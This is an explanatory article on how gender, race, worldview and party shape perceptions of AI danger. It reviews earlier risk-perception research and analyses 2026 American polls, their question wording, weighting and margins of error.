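# Who sees advanced AI as dangerous: divides by gender, race, age, worldview and party

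## How gender, race and values shaped risk judgements before AI

Pollsters in many countries now ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous, and the answers differ by gender, race, age, political party and outlook on society. Most questions ask only about "AI", but some ask about advanced AI, meaning systems at least as capable as today's best, including future ones that might escape human control. Earlier research on nuclear power, pollution, pesticides and guns found similar divides, with American women and people of colour repeatedly seeing more danger than white men did. Researchers have argued since the early 1990s about why, and their explanations lead to different predictions about who will fear a new technology.

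### Dread and unfamiliarity

Risk perception is a person's judgement of how dangerous something is, as distinct from any measured probability of harm. In the late 1970s Paul Slovic, a psychologist at the Oregon institute Decision Research, and several colleagues studied what ordinary people respond to when they judge risk. They asked college students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, to rate how risky each of 30 hazards was. Participants also rated whether people run each risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, whether the harm is immediate or delayed by years, how familiar the hazard is and how much dread it arouses.

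Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end on every undesirable quality. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but participants rated them as more familiar, more voluntary and less dreaded. Slovic's group could predict the risk ratings almost perfectly using only how much dread a hazard aroused and how likely people thought an accident was to kill.

In later work Slovic sorted the qualities into two broad dimensions. Dread covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and unfamiliarity covers those that seem new, invisible, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by science. Dread is the main factor that raises a hazard's rating. Unfamiliarity matters more after something goes wrong, because people take a small accident in a system they do not understand as a warning of larger ones.

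All of this explains why people fear one hazard more than another. It leaves open why two people looking at the same hazard disagree.

### The white male effect

By the early 1990s, several dozen studies had found that men judge risks to be smaller than women do, but race had received much less attention. Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994) examined gender and race together in *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*. Interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,512 English-speaking Americans between November 1992 and January 1993, with a response rate of 50.7%. Respondents rated the health risk to the American public from each of 25 hazards as almost none, slight, moderate or high, scored from 1 to 4. The hazards included technologies (nuclear power, food irradiation, genetically engineered bacteria, commercial air travel), habits such as smoking and suntanning, and environmental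 conditions such as radon, ozone depletion and climate change.

On all 25 hazards, women gave more "high risk" answers than men, and people of colour gave more than white people. But most of the difference was between white men and everyone else. Averaged over all hazards, white men scored 2.8, white women and nonwhite men 3.1, and nonwhite women 3.3. White men differed significantly from white women on every hazard and from nonwhite men on 20. Nonwhite men and nonwhite women differed significantly only on stress. In American surveys, white men rate many hazards as less risky than white women and people of colour do, a pattern researchers came to call the white male effect.

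Flynn and colleagues took the result as evidence against biological accounts of the gender difference. If women worry more because they bear and raise children, then women of colour should worry more than men of colour, but the two groups judged risks similarly. Ignorance of science also seemed a poor explanation, because a separate study by Richard Barke, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Slovic found that women who were physical scientists rated nuclear technologies as riskier than their male colleagues did.

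The argument from biology relied on a small part of the sample, only 97 nonwhite men and 117 nonwhite women. The researchers pooled Black, Hispanic, American Indian and Asian respondents to get even those numbers. The averages for nonwhite men and women still differed by 0.2 points, compared with 0.3 for white men and women. With so few nonwhite respondents, the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

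The white male effect itself is more robust, though modest. Being a white man correlated with the overall risk score at 0.33, or about a tenth of the variation between individuals. The figure fell only to 0.31 when Flynn and colleagues controlled for education, income, political orientation, age, children at home and a person's sense of control over health risks. So differences in income and education don't fully explain why white men saw less risk.

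Not all white men shared the outlook; a minority with very low risk ratings pulled down the average for the whole group. To identify them, the researchers ranked white men by their risk scores and removed them one at a time, lowest first, until the average of the remaining white men matched that of everyone else. They had to remove 246 of the 616, or 40%. The literature usually gives a smaller share. Finucane, Slovic and colleagues (2000), in *Gender, race, and perceived risk*, attributed the 1994 result primarily to 30% of white men, and the statistician Andrew Gelman (2005), in *the white male*, quoted a line from Finucane and Slovic that gives the figure as "about 30 percent". The accepted manuscript of the 1994 paper supports 40%.

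Equally low scores were less common in other groups. About 15% of white women and 11% of nonwhite respondents scored below the highest score among the 246 low-scoring white men. Flynn and colleagues then compared these men with all 1,243 other respondents.

| Share of each group (%) | 246 low-scoring white men | All other respondents |
|---|---|---|
| College or postgraduate degree | 42.7 | 26.3 |
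| Household income above $50,000 | 32.1 | 21.0 |
| Politically conservative | 48.0 | 33.2 |
| Trust government and industry to manage technological risks | 48.0 | 31.1 |
| Trust the experts and engineers behind nuclear plants | 62.6 | 39.7 |
| Think the country has gone too far on equal rights | 42.7 | 30.9 |
| Would deny residents the power to close a badly run nuclear plant | 50.4 | 25.1 |

The two groups did not differ in age. They differed most on whom to trust with a dangerous technology and whether the neighbours should have a say. They differed less in education and politics, and less still in income. However, "all other respondents" includes 370 white men as well as every woman and person of colour in the sample. Some of the differences in the table may therefore reflect how white men differ from the rest of the country, rather than anything particular to people with low risk scores.

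Finucane and colleagues followed up with a new national survey. White men again stood apart in their risk ratings, worldviews, trust and the stigma they attached to risky things, but the researchers concluded that the distinction between white men and others was "more complex than originally thought". One complication was that Asian men resembled white men in their view of certain risks. Similarly, a 2003 study by Palmer found that Taiwanese American men rated health and technology risks low compared with Taiwanese American women, white women, African Americans and Mexican Americans, so the pattern does not depend on being white. *Gender, race, and perceived environmental risk* tested whether the effect would persist amid visible pollution, using a survey along the industrial stretch of the Mississippi between Baton Rouge and New Orleans that residents call "Cancer Alley". Women there still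 worried more than men and Black residents more than white ones, and white men with unusually accepting views accounted for much of the difference.

### Worldviews and the defence of identity

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the British anthropologist Mary Douglas and the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that every society faces more dangers than it can attend to, and that people pick out the ones that fit their criticisms of how others live. People more easily believe that an activity is dangerous when it is disreputable than when it is admired. This theory could explain why a person's values and fears go together.

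Douglas and Wildavsky described people's cultural worldviews, their general preferences about how society should be ordered, along two dimensions. "Group" is the degree to which a person's life takes place within a community and depends on it. Individualists, at the low end, expect people to fend for themselves, while communitarians, at the high end, expect people to rely on one another. "Grid" is the degree to which rank, sex, race, office or family decides who may do what. Hierarchists accept such distinctions, while egalitarians want every role open to everyone. On environmental danger, the theory holds that egalitarians and communitarians readily believe industry is harming people, because the harm justifies restraining commerce they already think unjust. It holds that individualists doubt the harm because they want to leave markets alone, and that hierarchists doubt it because they hear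 a charge of incompetence against the people in command.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and several colleagues, including Slovic, developed a way to test this theory with surveys. Their research programme is named after its central idea, cultural cognition, which holds that people judge risks in ways that fit their cultural worldview. *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, by Kahan, presents it as one of several attempts to test Douglas and Wildavsky's theory with data. The researchers measure worldview by asking how strongly people agree with a series of statements. One statement on the scale from egalitarianism to hierarchy is "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country", which Flynn and colleagues had used in their own survey a decade earlier. One on the scale from communitarianism to individualism is "The government interferes far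 too much in our everyday lives". Kahan's group averages each person's answers on each scale and splits the sample at the two medians, which yields four cultural groups. A "hierarchist" in these studies is therefore anyone more hierarchical than the median respondent, not necessarily someone with extreme views.

The group first applied the scales to the white male effect in a working paper, *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2005), and then published a substantially revised version, *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2007). The figures that follow are from the working paper. Interviewers surveyed 1,844 American adults by telephone between June and September 2004, including an extra 242 African Americans to make comparisons by race more reliable. The response rate was 42%. Respondents said how far they agreed that pollution,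 global warming and living near a nuclear plant were dangerous, and the researchers combined the three answers into a score for environmental concern.

White men averaged 2.83 on this score, white women 3.13, Black women 3.31 and Black men 3.33. The near-identical averages for Black men and Black women, based on 407 people, give the 1994 finding stronger support, at least for environmental risks. On guns, Black women saw more danger than Black men. Worldviews also differed sharply by race and sex. Among white men, 49% were both hierarchical and individualist, compared with 31% of white women, 11% of Black women and 8% of Black men. Half or more of Black respondents were both egalitarian and communitarian. The next table combines worldview with race and sex.

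| Average environmental concern | Hierarchical individualists | Hierarchical communitarians | Egalitarian individualists | Egalitarian communitarians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 2.61 | 2.80 | 3.10 | 3.23 |
| White women | 2.90 | 3.07 | 3.28 | 3.35 |
| Black men | 3.21 | 3.33 | 3.25 | 3.38 |
| Black women | 3.31 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.34 |

White men's risk judgements vary most with worldview, by 0.62 points from one end of the table to the other. White women's vary by 0.45 points and Black respondents' hardly at all, although the sample includes only about a dozen Black men who are hierarchical individualists. White men and white women differ by 0.29 points among hierarchical individualists and by 0.12 points among egalitarian communitarians, and the latter difference is not statistically significant.

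Kahan and colleagues found that being female and being Black each predicted greater environmental concern in a model that included education, income, age, party and ideology. The race difference disappeared when they added the two worldview scales, but the sex difference disappeared only when they also added a separate term for white male hierarchists. They therefore attributed all of the sex and race variation in environmental concern to that group's extreme scepticism.

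The wording is somewhat stronger than the numbers justify. Hierarchists make up 68% of the white men in the sample, so a model that sets them aside removes most of the people whose attitudes need explaining. Among egalitarian individualists, white men were also significantly less concerned than white women before any statistical adjustment, by 0.18 points. Better evidence for a link with values is that concern was lower among people with more hierarchical values, and it fell more steeply for men than for women. A plain difference between the sexes would have stayed the same size at every level of hierarchy.

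Kahan and colleagues explained the slopes by a process they called cultural status anxiety in 2005 and identity-protective cognition in 2007. The second term, which lasted, means dismissing or accepting evidence of a danger to defend the standing of one's group. A man with a hierarchical outlook earns respect by holding authority in business or government. If industry is poisoning people, the men who run it deserve blame, so he has a reason to doubt the claim. A woman with the same outlook earns respect mainly at home, so the accusation threatens her less. Individualists of both sexes earn respect in the market, so the researchers expected individualism to reduce environmental fears about equally in men and women. The data showed no clear difference between the sexes in this effect.

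If the process works as described, it should sometimes make hierarchists more fearful than other people. Kahan and colleagues tested this with abortion. They reasoned that legal abortion threatens the standing of women who have built their lives around motherhood, and they asked respondents whether women who get abortions endanger their health. Here hierarchists saw more danger than egalitarians did. Among white respondents, hierarchical women saw more danger than hierarchical men, while egalitarian women and men did not differ significantly. A general boldness in white men, or a general trust in science, probably would not produce this reversal.

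Worldview did not explain every difference. Black respondents saw more danger in abortion than white respondents even after Kahan and colleagues controlled for worldview. After seeing the data, they conjectured that Black Americans endorse traditional family norms partly to rebut stereotypes. A single survey also cannot show that people judge risks defensively, only that certain values and fears occur together, and Kahan and colleagues called for experiments to identify the mental process that connects them.

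### Three explanations and a new technology

The oldest explanation is vulnerability. Flynn and colleagues suggested that white men may feel safer because they run many hazardous activities and profit from them, while women and nonwhite men have less power over hazards and gain less from them. Some of the vulnerability is physical. In their survey, 45% of white respondents agreed that there were serious environmental health problems where they lived, compared with about 65% of people of colour. Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2004) examined the idea in *Discrimination, vulnerability, and justice in the face of risk*, using a national survey of 1,192 people that measured how vulnerable respondents felt and whether they thought environmental burdens fell unjustly. According to Kahan and colleagues, that study showed that such attitudes play a part in risk perception, but sex and race still predict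 it after controlling for these attitudes.

If vulnerability explains how people judge risk, those more likely to be harmed by a new technology should worry about it more. Workers whose jobs a machine can do should fear it more than workers whose jobs it cannot, and differences between men and women or between racial groups should narrow among people in similar positions. White men would not necessarily be the least worried. If the technology threatens well-paid office work before manual work, some of the people who felt safest about chemical plants have good reason to worry about it.

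Differences in trust in institutions may also explain the divides. The white men who rated risks low in 1994 trusted nuclear engineers, government and industry far more than other people did, and people who believe a hazard is competently managed will rate it as smaller. Slovic (1999), in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, stressed how hard such trust is to maintain and argued for involving the public in decisions about risk to make them more legitimate. If trust drives the divides, opinion about a new technology should depend on who builds and regulates it, and confidence in nuclear engineers need not carry over to software executives. A scandal or a change of government could also shift opinion within months, much faster than people's jobs or values usually change. This is hard to test because trust and values are linked. Hierarchists, for example, may trust the authorities because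 they approve of authority.

If identity defence explains risk judgements, who sees a technology as dangerous should depend on what it comes to stand for. If people see it as an achievement of private enterprise under attack from regulators, hierarchical and individualist white men should dismiss its dangers, and the gap between men and women should be widest among people with hierarchical views. If the same men come to see it as a surveillance tool, or as taking away the work that earns them respect, they should be among the most alarmed.

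Kahan collected data in the spring of 2013 and published it on the website of his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project. White men who were both hierarchical and individualist, less than a sixth of the population, worried much less than other Americans about climate change and guns. But they worried more about handgun restrictions, environmental regulation, the decriminalisation of marijuana and privately owned drones, which were then a fairly new technology.

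That flexibility is also the identity account's weak point. One can explain almost any divide after the fact by finding a cultural meaning that fits it, so the account makes a prediction only if someone specifies the meaning in advance, as Kahan and colleagues did for abortion. The account does allow for technologies that acquire no cultural meaning. In the 2013 data, genetically modified food worried Americans more than almost any other risk on the list, yet white hierarchical individualist men rated its risk about the same as everyone else did.

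## What polls about dangerous AI ask, and how precisely they measure groups

In American polls from 2026, the share of people who see danger in AI ranges from about a quarter to four fifths. Much of that range comes from differences in what the polls ask. The gaps between groups also change with the question, so a finding that women or Democrats fear AI more applies to a particular wording and sample.

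### Four kinds of question

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asks people to weigh their concern about AI against their excitement. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. The 37% are hard to interpret because they could be very worried and very excited or not much of either. Quinnipiac University asks about each feeling separately. Its March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 80% of adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited, so at least 15% were both.

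Quinnipiac also asks whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In April 2025, 44% expected more harm and 38% more good, and by March 2026 the figures were 55% and 34%. Respondents give a forecast rather than a feeling, but only about ordinary life, so someone who finds AI useful at work and also thinks it might one day escape human control could still answer "more good".

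Questions about human survival bear more directly on advanced AI. Quinnipiac released a second poll under the same title on 30 September 2026, after warnings about AI agents acting outside their makers' control. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of adults were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 25% were not. On everyday life, 53% still expected more harm than good. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming it. The 33% figure understates how many people fear autonomous AI, because respondents had to pick one. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published the same month, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

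The polling company YouGov got a much lower figure in *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), a survey it published in March. It asked 2,177 adult citizens how concerned they were, "if at all", about "the possibility that a technology will cause the end of the human race". Some 41% were very or somewhat concerned, 45% were not and 14% were unsure. The question did not name AI, so respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons or engineered viruses.

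The YouGov and Quinnipiac polls differ in more than that one word, so they can't show how much each difference contributed to the 32-point gap between their results. Quinnipiac asked about a technology that "could potentially threaten" survival, which is a weaker claim than "will cause the end". It also asked half a year later and by telephone. YouGov let people answer "not sure", but excluding them only raises its figure to about 48%.

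Other pollsters ask how likely disaster is. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll by the magazine The Argument in which 27% of 3,008 registered voters said that AI was likely to make humanity go extinct. In September, the news site Politico commissioned a poll of 2,064 adults that used a graded scale. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Counting the "moderate" answers as seeing a danger raises the share from 37% to 63%, a majority. Pollsters can also specify a time period, as the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) did by asking about the risk of extinction within 10 and within 50 years.

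### Does "How concerned are you?" invite concern?

The usual criticism of questions beginning "How concerned are you" is that they suggest some concern is normal. YouGov adds "if at all" to try to soften this. A deeper problem is that a person may be very concerned about extinction either because they think it likely or because it would be terrible however unlikely it is. This may partly explain why 73% of adults worry about human survival when only 27% of voters think extinction is likely.

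Answer options can also tilt the result. In 2025 the polling company Verasight asked 1,509 adults how concerned they were about "AI dominating humans". It offered three levels of concern (extremely, very and somewhat) but only one option for no concern, "not at all concerned". Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports a headline figure of 69% concerned, but only 41% were extremely or very concerned.

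Polls can also understate concern. About a week after Quinnipiac found 80% concerned, YouGov's *AI* (2026) gave 1,099 people a list of feelings about advances in AI and told them to select all that applied. In that poll, 47% ticked "concerned" and 54% ticked "cautious". People tend to tick only the words on a list that fit best, so the 47% is probably too low.

The alternatives a poll question offers can affect the answers even more than its verb does. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an American group that favours regulating AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. In AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), 63% supported a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's when the alternative was no regulation. In the same sample, support fell to 21% when the alternative was mandatory safety measures for AI companies.

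The AIPI poll suggests that questions can inflate concern more in some groups than in others, which distorts comparisons between them. Asked whether they were "more excited about growth in artificial intelligence or more concerned about the risks", 65% of women and 47% of men said they were concerned. Asked whether they agreed that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems", 83% of women and 84% of men agreed. The second item also included a call for Congress to address the risk and gave no opposing argument, and agreement was so high that the groups had little room to differ.

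Even within one question, the gap between groups depends on which answers the analyst counts as concern. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI, a gap of 21 points. Including those who were "somewhat concerned" narrows the gap to 11 points (89% against 78%).

### Who answers and how much each answer counts

Quinnipiac uses live interviewers, who call random landline and mobile numbers. Pew repeatedly surveys a probability panel, whose members it recruits by random sampling. To include people without home internet, it used to supply tablets and data plans, and it now interviews some members by telephone. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania also used a probability panel for its AI survey of June and July. YouGov has an opt-in panel, whose members volunteer, and picks respondents who together resemble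 the adult population.

The difference matters because calculations of sampling error assume random selection. An opt-in panel's published margin of error holds only if the pollster's adjustments have removed whatever makes volunteers unusual. This is a concern for questions about AI because people who sign up for online surveys are presumably more comfortable with computers than average, and it isn't clear whether that makes them more or less afraid of AI. Random samples have a milder version of the problem, because many of the people selected never take part.

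Pollsters weight their samples by counting some answers more heavily, so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, race and education. YouGov's technology survey used ten such traits, including past votes. Its weights ran from 0.051 to 6.006, so one respondent counted more than a hundred times as much as another.

Weighting corrects for an unbalanced sample, but it makes the results less precise. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, D, which is roughly one plus the square of the standard deviation of the weights when their average is one. YouGov reported a standard deviation of 0.901, giving a D of about 1.81, so its 2,177 interviews were about as informative as 1,200 unweighted ones. The loss of precision varies between polls. *AI Principles* (2026), a February survey by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had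 a margin of error of 4.7 points with 1,004 likely voters. AIPI's margin was 4.2 points with almost the same number.

### Margins for a group and for a gap

If a pollster drew random samples again and again, about 95% of the results would fall within the margin of error of the true figure. For a share p among n people, the margin is

margin = 1.96 × √( D × p(1 − p) / n )

The 95% margin of error is largest when p is 50%. Without weighting (D = 1), that maximum is 98/√n percentage points, or about 3 points for 1,000 people and 10 points for 100.

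A gap between two groups has a wider margin than either group, because both figures can be off:

margin of gap = 1.96 × √( D₁ × p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + D₂ × p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

The margin of error for the gap between two groups equals the square root of the sum of the two squared group margins. A February poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, had margins of 4.0 points for all adults, 6.4 for Republicans and 6.1 for Democrats (AP-NORC, 2026). The margin for the gap between the parties was therefore about 8.8 points, more than twice the margin for all adults. Many pollsters leave readers to calculate this themselves. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) provides subgroup margins only on request, according to its method sheet.

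### What 1,007 voters can show

AIPI's June sample included 702 white, 185 Black and 55 Hispanic voters. The simple margin of error for 55 people is 98/√55, or 13.2 points, and each respondent moves the unweighted result by almost 2 points.

Weighting widens the margin of error. Without it, the margin for 1,007 people would be 3.1 points, but AIPI reported 4.2, which implies a design effect (D) of about 1.85. If the same D applies within each group, the margin for Hispanic voters is about 18 points. AIPI found that 37% of them were concerned about AI's risks, so the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 55%. D probably differs somewhat between groups (AP-NORC's margins imply values from about 1.6 for Republicans to 2.1 for Democrats), but AIPI's tables give a margin only for the whole sample.

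Weighting also hides how few people some percentages describe. Hispanic voters were 5% of those interviewed and Black voters 18%, but AIPI weighted each group to 11% of the total. The two groups therefore affect the national result equally, although AIPI interviewed less than a third as many Hispanic voters as Black voters. Some pollsters print only weighted counts, as CBS News/YouGov (2026) did in tables from May. AIPI's weighted count for Hispanic voters would be about 111, which gives a simple margin of error of 9 points, while the number actually interviewed gives 13.

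The next table compares the gaps between groups on AIPI's question about excitement and concern with their margins of error. The margins assume shares near 50%, and the weighted ones use a D of 1.85.

| Groups compared | Interviews | Gap in share concerned (points) | Simple margin of gap | Margin after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 533 and 474 | 18 | 6.2 | 8.4 |
| Democrats and Republicans | 362 and 339 | 9 | 7.4 | 10.1 |
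| White and Black voters | 702 and 185 | 26 | 8.1 | 11.0 |
| White and Hispanic voters | 702 and 55 | 25 | 13.7 | 18.7 |
| Hispanic and Black voters | 55 and 185 | 1 | 15.1 | 20.5 |

The gender gap and both gaps between white voters and other groups are larger than chance would easily produce. The party gap meets that standard only if weighting is ignored. The 1-point difference between Hispanic and Black voters doesn't show that the two groups agree, because the true gap could be close to 20 points in either direction.

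A poll can also miss a gap that exists. If the true gap is exactly as large as the margin, the measured gap will fall below the margin by chance about half the time. For polls to detect a gap four times out of five, the true gap has to be about 1.4 times the margin. For a sample like AIPI's, that means about 12 points between men and women, 14 between the parties, 16 between white and Black voters and 27 between white and Hispanic voters.

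Several published gaps are smaller than that. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Donald Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In YouGov's technology survey, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. A poll of AIPI's size would often miss gaps of 9 or 10 points. YouGov could detect its 9-point gap because it interviewed about 735 Democrats and 557 Republicans, for a margin of roughly 7 points. In March, Quinnipiac found that 87% of women and 73% of men were concerned, a 14-point gap that a poll of AIPI's size would detect most of the time.

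Long sets of tables can make chance differences look real. AIPI broke down 25 questions about AI by 18 overlapping groups, which allows hundreds of comparisons. Even if two groups held identical views on everything, about one comparison in 20 would exceed its margin of error by chance, so a striking gap on a single question needs support from another poll.

Testing for the white male effect is harder still, because it requires splitting each racial group by gender, which AIPI's tables don't do. If its Hispanic respondents were split evenly, there would be about 27 men and 27 women, and the result for each group would have a margin of error of about 25 points after weighting.

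## The gender gap

American women expect more harm and much less benefit from AI than American men do. The most detailed recent figures come from Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026). In February, Pew asked 5,119 adults what effect AI would have over the next 20 years on society and on them personally.

| Expected effect of AI (%) | Society: men | Society: women | Personally: men | Personally: women |
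|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 22 | 11 | 29 | 17 |
| Negative | 36 | 43 | 27 | 33 |
| Equally positive and negative | 30 | 31 | 27 | 27 |
| Not sure | 12 | 15 | 16 | 22 |
| Net score (positive minus negative) | −14 | −32 | +2 | −16 |

### One table, three gaps

Men and women differ by 7 points in the share who expect a negative effect on society and by 11 points in the share who expect a positive one. Their net scores differ by 18 points, the sum of the two gaps. Net scores run from −100 to +100, twice the range of percentages, so the 18-point gap is not comparable with the 14-point gap in concern that Quinnipiac found in March.

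The 7-point gap comes closest to measuring who sees AI as dangerous. If half of Pew's respondents were women and its design effect was similar to AIPI's, the margin of error for that gap is just under 4 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But women differ from men more in doubting AI's benefits than in expecting harm. This is also true of the personal question, where the gap is 6 points on negative answers and 12 on positive ones.

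Part of this imbalance arises because more women than men were unsure. Among those who gave an opinion, 51% of women and 41% of men expected a negative effect on society, a gap of 10 points instead of 7. The gap on positive answers barely changes, from 11 points to 12. On the personal question, the gap on negative answers grows from 6 points to 10.

Excluding unsure respondents assumes that they would have answered like other people of their sex, which Pew's data can't show. Some may know less about AI, since 55% of men but only 41% of women said they had heard a lot about it. Others may know as much as the people who gave a definite answer but be more willing to admit that a 20-year forecast is guesswork.

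The gender gap also depends on the danger. In October 2025 the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, surveyed 803 Maryland adults and asked those who had heard at least a little about AI about seven concerns. *Gender Differences in Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (Grutzik, 2025) reports that 67% of women and 50% of men were very concerned about AI replacing jobs, and 72% and 56% about its effect on education and critical thinking. On misinformation and identity theft, women and men differed by 3 points or less, but more than 80% of each were very concerned, which left little room for a gap. The gap was also small on the loss of face-to-face contact, at 57% and 55%, though a larger one was possible there. A good explanation of the gender gap should therefore account for why it is wide on jobs and nearly absent on the loss of face-to-face contact.

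The gender gap predates the widespread use of chatbots. In the 2021 study *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, men saw significantly less risk than women in driverless cars, medical diagnosis by AI and AI generally.

### Risk orientation and risk exposure

In *Explaining Women's Skepticism toward Artificial Intelligence* (PNAS Nexus, January 2026), Sophie Borwein of the University of British Columbia, Beatrice Magistro of Northeastern University and three co-authors proposed two causes of the gap. One is risk orientation, a person's general willingness to accept uncertainty. The other is risk exposure, how likely AI is to harm that person, for example through their job.

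The data are older than the publication date suggests. They were collected in November 2023 from YouGov's opt-in panel, according to Caltech, which employs co-author R. Michael Alvarez. The 3,049 respondents in the United States and Canada rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that generative AI's risks outweigh its benefits for them and their communities. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, according to The Brighter Side's *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*.

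Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* reports that women were about 11% more likely to think the risks outweigh the benefits. In fact, women's average agreement with that statement was about 11% higher than men's. The gap is half a point on a ten-point scale, and both averages are just below the midpoint, so on average neither women nor men agreed. The researchers considered the gap similar in size to the one in attitudes to foreign trade, where women have long been more protectionist.

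To measure risk orientation, Borwein's group offered respondents a hypothetical choice between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,000, which are worth the same on average. Women chose the certain $1,000 more often than men did at every level of education.

Exposure was harder to measure because nobody knew in 2023 whose work AI would damage. The researchers mainly used education as a stand-in, reasoning that graduates can adapt more easily, and checked it against ratings of how exposed each occupation is to automation and AI. Among people without a university degree, women's jobs were more exposed than men's. *Women are avoiding the very technology that threatens them most* (Munis, 2026) cites a Brookings analysis that identified 6.1 million American workers whose jobs AI is most likely to disrupt and who are least able to adapt. Of these workers, 86% are women, and many are receptionists,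 administrative assistants and clerks.

Of the two factors, risk orientation seems to matter more. Among people who chose the gamble, men and women rated AI's risks about equally, and a clear gap appeared only among those who preferred the sure $1,000. Graduates of both sexes saw less risk than non-graduates, but the gender gap remained in both groups. Borwein told Munis that women saw more risk whether their jobs were highly complementary to AI or likely to disappear because of it. Exposure may account for some of the gap, since more women than men do work that is vulnerable to AI, but it can't explain why women worry more than men in similar positions.

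Men and women who both took the sure sum still disagreed about AI, so risk orientation doesn't explain the whole gap either. This may be partly because the measure, a single choice, groups mildly and extremely cautious people together, and the women in that group may be more cautious than the men. Men and women who gambled agreed about AI, but they were only part of the sample, so a modest gap between them could have gone unnoticed. The results therefore rank the two causes but don't show what percentage of the gap each explains.

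### An experiment with job gains

Survey answers can show that cautious women distrust AI without showing that uncertainty is the reason, so the researchers ran a preregistered experiment. Each participant read about a company considering generative AI and learned the probability that adopting it would create more jobs than it destroyed. This probability varied at random from 30% to 100%. Participants then rated their support for adoption on a five-point scale.

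When job gains were certain, men and women supported AI adoption about equally. As the probability of job gains fell, support fell faster among women, and at 30% it averaged 2.63 among women and 2.98 among men. Women also became more favourable to government regulation as job losses became more likely, while men's views on regulation hardly changed, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men*.

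Magistro concluded that the gap "really seems to be about aversion to uncertainty", but it may instead reflect women putting more weight on people losing their jobs. The only certain outcome in the experiment was a good one, so as the outcome became less certain it also became worse. A 30% chance of job gains is worse than a 70% chance but just as uncertain. If women disliked uncertainty itself, the gap should be widest near a 50% chance of job gains and narrow as a bad result becomes almost sure. If they put more weight on job losses, it should keep widening. Testing a 0% chance of job gains would help separate the two explanations.

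The open-ended answers in the same study fit Pew's finding that women are more doubtful about AI's benefits. Women were 6 to 7 points more likely than men to say they did not know what AI's benefits are, and 2 to 3 points more likely to say they were unsure or that there were none.

### Do women simply know and use AI less?

The gender gap in attitudes has persisted even as women have nearly caught up with men in using chatbots, which suggests that unfamiliarity does not explain it. In 2024, 39% of men and 28% of women told Pew Research Center they had used a chatbot. By February 2026, the figures were 50% and 47%. Pew's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years* shows that in August 2024, 22% of men and 12% of women expected AI to affect the United States positively. In 2026, when Pew asked about "society" instead, the figures were 22% and 11%. Pew changed the wording of both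 questions slightly between the surveys, but hardly enough to hide a large shift.

Having used a chatbot is a weak measure of experience with AI, however. Men are still more likely than women to use one every day (27% against 20%) and to say that chatbots help their productivity (35% against 25%), so their greater optimism may reflect better experiences with AI. Women may also be penalized more for using it. Munis cites a study in which people judged female engineers less competent than male colleagues who had produced identical AI-assisted work.

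British data suggest that differences in use don't fully explain the gender gap. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a survey about the systems behind chatbots, found that how much people used these systems was the best predictor of their attitudes, followed by gender. Men were more enthusiastic and less concerned than women, and more likely to believe that the benefits would exceed the harms.

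Male AI experts are also more optimistic about AI than female experts. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 experts between August and October 2024, drawn from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Among them, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, while 12% of men and 23% of women expected a negative one. The gap in positive answers was 27 points, compared with 10 points among the public. In the same survey, 53% of male experts and 30% of female experts were more excited than concerned about AI.

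The gender gap in percentage points is narrower among the public than among experts partly because few ordinary Americans of either sex are optimistic, which limits how far apart their percentages can be. Comparing odds, the ratio of positive answers to all other answers, allows for this. Men's odds of a positive answer are about twice women's among the public and three times women's among experts, so the gap is still wider among experts.

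The experts are not a random sample, and Pew did not weight their answers. The conferences covered ethics and social science as well as engineering, so some of the difference could arise if more of the women came from fields more critical of AI. The type of employer can't explain much of the 27-point gap, because experts in companies were only 8 points more positive than those at universities. That is too small a difference to produce the gap even if every man worked in industry and every woman at a university.

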